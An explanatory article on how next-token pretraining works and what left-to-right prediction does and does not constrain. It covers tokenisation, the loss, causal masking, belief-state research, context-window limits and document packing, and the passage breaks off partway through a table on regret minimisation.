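# Next-token training and what left-to-right prediction constrains in language models

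## How next-token training works

Developers first train most language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In this stage, called pretraining, a model processes a very large body of existing text and learns to give a probability to each possible next token from the text before it. The idea is older than neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Andrey Markov, who treated text as a chain of dependent symbols, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 estimated the next character from counts of what had followed the same few characters elsewhere. The usual technical name is causal language modelling. The word "causal" here doesn't refer to cause and effect, but means that each prediction depends only on earlier text.

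A persistent criticism of next-token training is that a model trained to produce one word after another can only improvise. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a growing belief that such a model is "merely an impressive improv artist". This criticism combines several claims, some about the training objective and others actually about the network's architecture, its data, how much text it can take in, or the procedure that turns its predictions into writing. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these models are trained and how they generate text.

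### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Many developers choose their tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example. In the string abcababc, the most frequent pair is ab. Writing d for ab shortens the string to dcddc, and writing e for dc shortens it again to ede. The eight characters are now three tokens, but the vocabulary is larger. In English, common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

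Once a text is a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole into one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is an identity that holds for any distribution over sequences, and it assumes nothing about how people write. A detective story still has a left-to-right factorisation even if its author chose the ending first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that, for every distribution over texts, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. The identity doesn't guarantee that a particular network can compute every factor, or that training will find the factors it can compute.

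### The next-token loss

The invented probabilities below are ones a model might assign to the four tokens of "The dog barked ." A special marker precedes the text so that the model has some input when it predicts the first word.

| What the model reads | Token that came next | Probability given to it | −ln of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | The | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| start marker, The | dog | 0.05 | 2.996 |
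| start marker, The, dog | barked | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| start marker, The, dog, barked | . | 0.40 | 0.916 |

By the chain rule, the model's probability for the whole text is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0004. The last column adds up to 7.824, which equals −ln 0.0004 because logarithms turn products into sums. Dividing by four gives 1.956 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is the next-token loss, the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about one in seven would have the same loss. Buchanan and colleagues cite a loss of 2.85 nats for an open version of GPT-2 on web text, which corresponds to a probability of about one in seventeen. Uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.82 nats.

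The sum uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. In the third row, the remaining 0.90 of the probability could be on "ran" and "slept" or on "purple", and the loss on this text would be the same. Over a large corpus the difference does affect the loss, because "The dog" recurs with many continuations. Baptista and colleagues show that minimising the expected loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, from the distribution of real text to the model's. The best achievable prediction at each position therefore gives every possible next token its true conditional probability.

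The loss also gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Doubling the probability of the correct token lowers the sum by 0.693 nats, whether that token is a full stop or the one word that determines the meaning of a contract.

### Training on every position at once

Most language models use the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. For the example text, its input has four positions: the start marker, "The", "dog" and "barked". The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a learned table and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. The lists then pass through a fixed stack of layers.

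Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions: it computes a score for each pair of positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to each position a mixture of content from the others in those proportions. Its feed-forward part then transforms every position separately. The list of numbers at one position after one layer is a hidden state. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, both parts add their output to what was already there:

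new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is thus a running total, and attention in the next layer can carry its contents to later positions.

The causal mask lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. Before attention converts its scores to weights, the mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. The position of "dog" can therefore draw on the start marker, "The" and itself, but not on "barked". The feed-forward part never mixes positions, so masking attention in every layer is enough to keep later text from influencing earlier positions. Without the mask, the position of "dog" could copy "barked" from the next one. The loss would fall close to zero, but the model would learn nothing it could use when the next word does not yet exist.

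The mask also reduces the computation needed for training. Because no position depends on what follows it, the hidden states for "The dog" are the same whether or not "barked" is present. One pass over the full text therefore gives the same predictions as separate passes over each prefix. A final step converts the last hidden state at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, the 0.05 for "dog" comes from the position of "The", and the 0.10 for "barked" comes from the position of "dog". The training program averages the four losses, calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would alter that average, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. In one run that Buchanan and colleagues describe, each update used 384 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, or nearly 400,000 predictions.

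This works only if every input is available before the pass begins. The input at the fourth position is "barked" because that is the word in the text, even though the model gave it a probability of only 0.10 and may have given "ran" a higher one. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, not from its own predictions. If the fourth input had to be the model's own prediction, the model would have to finish the third position before starting the fourth, and so process the positions one at a time.

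The drawback of teacher forcing is that the model never trains on the results of its own errors. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) emphasises that the next input is always the true token, however bad the model's prediction was. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a compromise called scheduled sampling, which begins with teacher forcing and gradually feeds the model more of its own output.

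### Generating text from a trained model

In autoregressive generation, the model's input is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the input. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. If the rule picks "ran" after "The dog", every later prediction depends on "The dog ran", and the program does not go back to replace "ran" with "barked". Because the causal mask keeps earlier hidden states from changing when a new token arrives, the software can store the intermediate results that attention needs from them and compute only the new position.

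The rule for choosing each token is separate from the next-token loss and can cause its own failures. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, no continuation of A has a probability above 0.3, and one continuation of B has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, even though a sequence starting with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Baptista and colleagues note that checking every possible sequence would avoid this, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. The common alternative is to sample each token according to its probability, often after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution.

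Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that discussions of next-token prediction often confuse teacher-forced training with autoregressive generation, and that the two fail in different ways. A model might predict accurately from true text but make errors when continuing its own output, and a procedure for checking and backtracking might correct those errors. But if training produced an inaccurate predictor, no such procedure can extract a plan that the model never learned.

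Pretraining is also no longer the only stage of training. Anthropic's glossary describes its model Claude as "not a bare language model" because further training has made it an assistant. Much of that further training, at Anthropic and elsewhere, is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring outputs more likely. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares pretraining and reinforcement learning as short computer programs that look almost alike. Both make certain tokens more likely given the tokens before them, but pretraining takes those tokens from existing text, while reinforcement learning takes them from outputs that earned a high reward. The finished assistant still writes one token at a time, but its training has created different incentives for the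 computation it does at earlier tokens.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Some properties of a pretrained transformer don't depend on the text it learned from. A causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens. Each token passes once through the same number of layers, so a hard prediction gets no more depth than an easy one. Pretraining scores the prediction at each position against the real text, with no separate score for whether the whole passage is true or coherent. Reinforcement learning keeps the mask and the fixed depth, which are part of the architecture, but replaces the position-by-position score with a reward for the whole output.

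The context window also limits prediction, because it is the largest number of earlier tokens the model can use. The chain rule conditions each token on everything before it, but a real model can only use so many tokens. The maximum was 4,096 for Meta's LLaMA 2 in 2023 and is one million for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The model's response also takes up room in the window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. A model can recall a fact from training that isn't in its window, and it can use a document in its window that wasn't in its training data. A failure caused by a short window can look like one caused by the training objective.

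Neither the loss nor the mask determines how the model computes a prediction. Barez and colleagues write that people who train neural networks "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The 0.10 for "barked" might come from a memorised frequency of the phrase, from an association between dogs and barking combined with some grammar, or from an estimate of where the sentence is heading. Any of these computations would give the same loss if it produced the same probability.

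Training can produce mechanisms that nobody designed. In one well-studied example, researchers found two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that work as a pair in a small two-layer transformer. The first copies information about each token to the position after it. The second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve whatever followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, the pair raises the probability of C. The pair appeared abruptly during training, at the same time as a sharp improvement in the model's use of its context. The survey by Barez and colleagues also covers cases in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm stays the same. An observer who knows the training objective therefore knows little about the mechanism and has to measure the hidden states to identify it.

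### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from hidden states. To test whether hidden states at nouns distinguish singular from plural, a researcher collects those states from many sentences, labels each one singular or plural, trains the classifier on some and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the hidden states contain the information.

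A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have detected something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even compute the property on its own. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and checking how much worse the same kind of probe does when trained on random labels, a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. If the gap is small, the probe's success is little evidence about the model.

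An intervention changes a hidden state while the model runs, to test whether the information in it affects the output. Researchers can remove information by subtracting the hidden state's component along the probe's direction. They can also add a chosen direction, which is called steering, or copy a hidden state from one run into another, which is called patching. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The dog" and on "The dogs", then rerun "The dog" with the noun's hidden state from "The dogs". If the model now assigns a higher probability to "bark" than to "barks", the output depends on information in the copied state about whether the noun is singular or plural.

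Interventions can mislead too. Removing information may change nothing because the model has a second copy elsewhere. Patching may change the output because the copied state carried several correlated properties, or because it put the network into a condition that never arises in normal use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with removal, new prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

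These distinctions matter most for claims that a model plans ahead. A probe at "dog" might predict fairly accurately that a later sentence will mention a postman even if the model has no plan to mention one, because whatever makes a postman likely may also help predict the next word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about events in stories, and adds that a stronger causal case requires an effect on both the later target and the text that prepares for it.

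## What a perfect next-token predictor would know about later text

The correct probability of a token depends on everything that could follow it. Take the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose that it continues in only three ways: "an accountant" with probability 0.6, "an auditor" with 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" with 0.3. The next token is an article, and its probability is the sum over the continuations that begin with it:

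P(an) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and P(a) = 0.3

After "an", an exact predictor gives "accountant" a probability of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.857, and "auditor" the rest. If a model underestimates "an" and gives it only 0.5, it can't give "an accountant" more than 0.5, however well it predicts the noun.

The exact probability of any token in any text is the total probability of all the complete continuations that start with it. The causal mask prevents the model from seeing the actual later text, but an exact predictor must still match the distribution of possible later texts.

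An exact predictor can sample "an" with probability 0.7 and only then sample "accountant" or "auditor", so it doesn't have to select a noun before it writes the article. Only experiments on trained models can show whether they select the noun first.

### Scoring whole sequences

Energy-based models make the dependence on later text explicit. Such a model gives a single score to a complete sequence, and the sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that, for sequences up to some maximum length, each energy-based model has exactly one next-token counterpart with the same distribution over texts, and vice versa.

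The conversion works on logits, the raw numbers that a model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Let s be the text so far, y a candidate token and r(s, y) the immediate score for adding y. The score of a whole sequence is the sum of its immediate scores. The logit q is then:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

V(s) = ln Σⱼ exp q(s, j)

Here s + y is the text with y appended, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens j. If y is the end marker, nothing can follow, so the V term drops out. V is a log-sum-exp, a soft version of the maximum. It is high when at least one continuation scores well, and somewhat higher when several do.

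The accountant example takes two steps. The scores below are invented to reproduce its probabilities, and the end marker after the noun scores zero.

| First token | Immediate score | Scores of the nouns that can follow | V | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0 | accountant 1.792, auditor 0 | ln(6 + 1) = 1.946 | 1.946 | 0.7 |
| a | 0.693 | bookkeeper 0.405 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.3 |

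The immediate scores give odds of two to one for "a" over "an", since exp 0.693 is about 2. Adding the value of the continuations changes the odds to seven to three for "an".

Recovering the immediate scores from the logits only requires subtracting V at each step. Computing the logits from the immediate scores requires working backwards from every possible ending, which for ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary means about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Training on text never performs this conversion explicitly. Blondel and colleagues show that the next-token loss and the corresponding loss for whole sequences have the same minimum, provided that the model can represent any function. At that minimum, the next-token model's logits already include V. They checked this on synthetic languages small enough to sum over every sequence. A transformer with a causal mask, trained on next tokens, reached the same loss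 as one without a mask, trained to score whole sequences, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training.

The result also applies to reinforcement learning, where the recursion is called the soft Bellman equation. Developers often reward whole outputs while penalising the model for drifting from its pretrained version. The ideal model multiplies each output's pretrained probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This model is an energy-based model, so its next-token logits include the value of rewards that arrive only at the end.

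Blondel and colleagues use the correspondence to argue that next-token training is not inherently short-sighted. In their view, the objective has the right minimum, and failures come from the difficulty of reaching it. They acknowledge that this gives a next-token model a hard task, because each logit has to combine an immediate score with a summary of all possible futures, and the network has to compute both from earlier text alone.

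### Belief states

The recursion specifies what the logits must equal but not what a network should store to compute them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using hidden Markov processes, which are simple text generators that move at random between a few unobserved source states and emit a token at each move. One of their examples repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and has three source states, one for each place in the cycle.

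A reader who starts at an unknown point can't see which source state is active and can only give each one a probability. That list of probabilities is the belief state. Each new token x updates it by Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

In this formula, η is the current belief, written as a row, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each next state. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

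Suppose the reader starts with a probability of one third for each state. After "01", the random bit must come next. After "10", the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases, the reader predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability. But if a 0 follows, the next token is certainly 0 after "010" and certainly 1 after "100". A reader who remembered only its next-token prediction after "01" or "10" would be unable to tell these cases apart.

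A belief state η contains enough information to calculate the probability of any string of future tokens. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the calculation, which is to multiply η by each token's table in order and add up the entries of the result.

To test whether transformers hold such beliefs, Shai and colleagues trained small ones on the output of these processes. One process, called Mess3, has three source states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs a reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear regression, a form of linear probe, from the 64 numbers in the network's final hidden state to the correct belief, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared in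 held-out data when the regression used only a fifth of the examples. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, contexts with different beliefs also tend to have different next-token probabilities, so the fractal alone doesn't show that the network keeps more than it needs for the next token. A better test is a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these beliefs as represented in the network. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that made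 no difference to the next token. No single layer held all of these distinctions, and the regression succeeded only with the hidden states of all layers together.

### Does the loss require belief states?

Shai and colleagues' explanation is that a distinction irrelevant now may change a later prediction. A recurrent network passes only a single state from each token to the next, so it must keep such distinctions to predict optimally. A transformer does not have to, because its later positions can attend to the earlier tokens again. In the example above, it could drop the difference between "01" and "10" at the second position and recover it at the third by attending to all three tokens.

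Sources disagree about how much this matters. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the 2024 result as showing that transformers that minimise the loss must represent the distribution over the entire future. Shai and colleagues more cautiously called this a hypothesis for transformers. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that individual hidden states need not meet this requirement. They define a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does, and point out that attention removes the pressure to form one at every position. In their theory, hidden states are guaranteed to be belief states if the model must also predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token.

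Teoh and colleagues have the stronger case on what the loss requires. The 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues show what training produced in small networks. That is still informative, because a transformer built by hand can solve the three-bit process without representing beliefs linearly. However, the experiments relied on probes and did not test whether the networks used the beliefs to make their predictions.

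Real text has no known list of source states, which makes the idea harder to test in ordinary language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got around this by adding a source. Jerpelea steered a small Google model along one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary text. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on this text. A linear regression on the new model's hidden states accounted for 49% of the variation in the exact belief about the active direction. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 41% on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction in recent words. Jerpelea attributes the 8-point difference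 to knowledge of which direction tends to follow which.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a larger Google model, Gemma-2-9B, for groups of features arranged like beliefs. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the mixture of features predicted next tokens better than any single feature did. Steering supported the interpretation in only one of the five, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

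Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and got results that point the other way. They trained models on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then briefly retrained them on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. When generalising, the models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. Two different boards can allow the same moves now but different ones later, so this grouping ignores the kind of distinction that Shai and colleagues found preserved. Both findings can be right, because a probe may recover information that a model hardly relies on when it learns something new.

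### When the exact probability is too hard to compute

For some texts, no efficient next-token model can supply the exact probabilities at all. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, construct such a case from logical formulas. Each text consists of a formula followed by a satisfying assignment, a string of ones and zeros that makes the formula true. One formula over four true-or-false variables is:

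(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

The string 1101, which sets A₃ to false and the others to true, satisfies the formula. A program can easily score a complete text. It substitutes the values and gives the text a score of zero if the formula is false, and otherwise a positive score that depends only on the text's length.

The first digit after the formula is the difficult one to predict. Eleven assignments satisfy the example formula, and eight of them start with 1. All eleven have the same length and therefore the same score, so the exact probability of 1 is 8/11. Computing it requires information about the solutions before any of them has been written.

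Lin and colleagues turn this into a proof by building a new formula with an extra variable at the front. The new formula has two kinds of solution: all zeros, or a 1 followed by any solution of the original. If the original has N solutions, the probability that the first digit is 1 is N / (N + 1). That is 11/12 for the example, and zero for a formula with no solution. A model that could compute this probability could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given formula has a solution. A fast method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are fast to check.

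Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists, even with a moderate amount of precomputed help for each input length, such as a trained model's parameters. If they are right, no amount of data or training computation can produce an exact next-token model for these texts unless the model's size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the text's length. Lin and colleagues prove that even approximating the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

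This is compatible with Blondel and colleagues' result that some causal transformer can approximate the ideal logits as closely as desired, because that result covers texts up to a fixed maximum length, while Lin and colleagues' result concerns how fast the model must grow as texts get longer. The hardness result is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary prose contains many such tokens. Lin and colleagues leave open how common the problem is among texts that are easy to check. They also find that a model can produce exactly the formulas that have solutions if it first writes extra symbols, which a reader later ignores. These symbols must come before the formula, because symbols added at the end give no extra power.

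Even when an efficient solution exists, training may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, for example, has a simple solution that next-token training fails to learn. The theorem of Blondel and colleagues doesn't address this problem, because it compares only the lowest possible losses, not how training reaches them. The training signal can also be weak. In the accountant example, giving "an" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7 raises the expected loss at that token by only about 0.02 nats.

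## Limited context windows and cut documents

An easy prediction becomes impossible if the token it depends on lies outside the context window. Take a text that opens with a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, continues with 1,000 filler tokens that never vary, and then repeats the bit. A model that can use only the last 500 tokens sees nothing but filler when it has to predict the repeat. If it gives 1 a probability of p, its expected loss on that token is:

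−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A larger model or more training text can't lower this minimum, because the input is the same whichever bit came first. With a window of 1,001 tokens, even a very small model could bring the loss close to zero.

Ordinary text contains milder cases. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) describes a passage in which some people go to a bar, meet old friends and order something. "Beer" is a likely continuation for a reader who remembers the bar, but the most recent words alone would also fit a three-course menu.

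Such failures barely affect the next-token loss. The unpredictable repeat adds 0.693 nats at one token, but only 0.0007 to the average over the whole text. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a general bound. Let I be the mutual information between past and future, which measures how much the earlier part of a text reveals about the later part. The best predictor with a window of w tokens has an average error of at most I / w relative to a predictor that reads everything.

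For a hidden Markov process, the mutual information I between past and future tokens is at most the logarithm of the number of source states. With 1,000 states, that is at most 6.9 nats, so a window of 691 tokens keeps the average error within 0.01 nats, however far apart the dependent tokens are. The bound holds because a badly predicted token carries information about the earlier text and stays in the window for later predictions.

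Sharan and colleagues warn that a model can have a low average loss and still fail to follow a story. They therefore suggest scoring predictions at selected points, much as a question-answering test does.

### Window length, reach and use

"Context window" can mean the length of the training sequences or the longest input a finished system accepts. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, puts the window in most pretraining at 8,192 tokens. Research models may train on far shorter sequences, such as the 64 tokens used in experiments on pre-caching (computing something early that only later predictions need). Developers often lengthen the window later by training further on longer texts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the advertised length as only "an input limit", and a system may accept inputs much longer than most of its training sequences.

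Some models also restrict how far back each attention layer can read. In sliding-window attention, each position reads only the latest W positions, including itself. Information can still travel further, because the oldest hidden state in the window may already contain information from earlier positions. Through L layers, the maximum distance is L(W − 1), so three layers with a window of 4 can carry information across 9 positions. The 500-token limit in the random-bit example therefore applies to the whole model rather than to a single layer.

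In practice, the reach is much shorter than the theoretical maximum. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the reach stays close to one window however many layers are stacked, because each step dilutes the information. Developers therefore often combine sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, which cover the whole context. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with three sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. Substituting sliding-window layers without other changes lowered performance, but enlarging them recovered most of the loss.

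DeLise and Cromelin (2026) measured how much information survives this relay in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They ran five models while keeping the stored attention results for only the latest 512 positions. Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler and then asked for the code, with four possible answers. Just after the code left this window, Meta's Muse Glimmer still chose correctly in all 100 trials and Mistral 7B in 97, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did so in only 32. Later positions had stored information about the code while it was still in the window. When the models instead started afresh from the last 512 tokens, accuracy was near the chance level of 25%. Both successful models use sliding-window layers, but they differ from the others in too many other ways to attribute their success to those layers.

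A model may also fail to use a token that is within its context window. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and found that they got worse at tracking changes and learning patterns from examples as inputs grew longer. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and it was lowest when the evidence was near the middle. The answer is in the input, so the ln 2 argument doesn't apply to these errors, and better training or a better architecture could remove them.

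### How a cut changes the training text

Training documents are rarely exactly as long as the context window. Padding the short ones would waste computation, so developers commonly join all the documents, with a marker after each, and cut the result into equal pieces. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* with documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a window of 8. The cuts fall after the 8th, 16th and 24th tokens and split three of the five documents, although only the 14-token one is too long for the window. Freeburg counts 35 pieces of 8,192 tokens each in *Moby-Dick*.

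Attention doesn't cross from one training sequence to another, so when a document is cut, the model predicts the later part without access to the earlier part. Ding and colleagues give an example in which a news report of an earthquake on Monday at 7 a.m. is followed by a summary that places it on "Monday morning". Suppose a cut separates the report from the summary, and every day of the week is equally likely without the report. The probabilities below are invented.

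| What the model reads | How it predicts the day | Probability of "Monday" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and start of summary | From the report | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Start of summary only | Equal probability for all seven days | 1/7 | 1.946 |
| Start of summary only | Half on the seven days, half on "an unknown day" | 1/14 | 2.639 |

Suppose a cut separates a summary from its source, and the next token in the summary is "Monday". The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on days of the week, and reserving half of it for an admission of ignorance adds 0.693 nats to the loss. If the trained model then writes such a summary without a source, it will name a specific day and be wrong six times out of seven. The same problem occurs in code when a cut separates a variable's definition from its use.

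Ding and colleagues argue that cutting documents teaches models to neglect sources even when they are present, whereas an exact predictor would guess only when the source was missing. In their toy process, a text starts with a random bit, and each later bit copies it with probability, say, 0.9. A model trained on whole texts predicts that the second bit will match the first with probability 0.9. A model trained on texts that have lost their first bit learns only how two copies relate, and two copies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Given a whole text, this model treats the original bit as another copy, so its loss on the second bit is 0.350 nats instead of 0.325. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this difference. Real corpora are less extreme because they also contain many uncut documents.

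### Testing a method with fewer cuts

Ding and colleagues' alternative, best-fit packing, cuts only documents longer than the window. It then places each document or piece in the sequence where it leaves the least empty space. In the five-document example, this still gives four sequences, of 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3 tokens. On a large collection of web text with a 2,048-token window, the method needed only 0.0024% more sequences than joining and cutting.

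The researchers trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of text, with windows of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code. They trained one model with each packing method in every setting. The results for the 2,048-token window include:

| Test | Joined and cut | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, average of eight scores | 46.71% | 48.92% |
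| Questions on passages altered to contradict known facts | 45.62% | 51.03% |
| Common sense and facts without a passage, average of six scores | 64.38% | 64.84% |
| Generated programs with an undefined name (lower is better) | 9.52% | 3.97% |

The gains were largest where the answer depended on the context and small where it depended on memorised knowledge. This fits the explanation that cutting documents makes models worse at using context. Ding and colleagues suggest that models still learn common facts because other documents repeat them, and that rare facts are more likely to be lost.

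### Packing, masking and training length since 2024

Under a plain causal mask, a token can attend to unrelated documents that precede it in the same sequence. A stricter mask confines attention to the current document. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, found that this raised average benchmark accuracy from 43.38% to 44.48%. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that the stricter mask worked best. The improvement is usually explained by the removal of distracting text, but they point out that the mask also shortens the contexts. With 8,192-token sequences, fewer than 1% of contexts reached the full length.

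Attending to neighbouring documents during training can help a model when the documents are related. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued training models on Wikipedia articles, then asked questions that combined facts from several of them. Google's Gemma 2 2B answered 58.64% correctly after training on one article per sequence, 64.63% with four and 57.73% with ten. Packing several articles into a sequence helped only when tokens could attend across articles. Each sequence contained articles from a list attached to the same question, whereas ordinary pretraining packs random documents together, so this result doesn't contradict the case for masking.

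The recipe in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines masking between documents with cut points that move on each pass through the data. A definition separated from its use in one pass can therefore share a window with it in the next, if the two are close enough to fit.

Longer training sequences require fewer cuts to documents but don't always produce better models. Zhu and colleagues trained models with context windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens on the same total amount of text, and those with shorter windows scored better on standard benchmarks, which consist largely of short questions. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that performance levelled off or fell once the training window was 15 to 32 times the average length of the test examples. Models still need long sequences to learn to use long inputs, so Zhu and colleagues start with very short windows and lengthen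 them during training. This improved scores on common benchmarks by up to 3.7% and made training up to 22% faster than using the full window throughout.

A longer window can also improve prediction while making it easier to overfit the training text. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) found in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* that, on a collection of simple stories, longer contexts lowered the loss on both training and new text, but usually more on the training text.

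### Acting on predictions with a limited window

A short window can also leave out the evidence that a model's predictions have stopped working. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) study this in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, where a next-token model guides a player's choices against an opponent. In the simplest version, the opponent picks a bit in each of T rounds and the player scores a point for guessing it. The player samples each guess from the model's prediction at a low temperature. Regret is the score per round from always making the best single guess, minus the player's score per round.

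A perfect predictor that always makes its best guess has an expected regret of at most zero on sequences from its training distribution, but its regret can be high on other sequences. For example, a model that always gives 1 a probability of one third will almost always guess 0. If an opponent plays only 1s, the model will win almost no rounds, while a player who always guessed 1 would win every round.

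If the model can read the whole history, there is a remedy that takes little computation. At each step, the model compares the performance of its own past predictions with that of a simple rule based on how often each bit has appeared. Once it falls behind the rule by more than a set margin, it follows the rule from then on. Mohri and colleagues prove that this makes the worst-case regret shrink towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the original model was.

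The change costs very little accuracy, because sequences from the original distribution rarely trigger the switch. The total variation distance between the old and new models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most:

|A| × T^(−α)

Here |A| is the number of possible actions and α is a setting that controls the margin. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and α = 2, the distance is at most two in a million.

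With a window of L tokens, no such remedy exists in general. The proof uses a de Bruijn sequence, a cycle of bits that contains every string of length L exactly once. For L = 2, one such cycle is 0011. The original model follows the cycle, and a second source always produces the opposite bit:

| Last two bits | Next bit from the original model | Next bit from the opposite source |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
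| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

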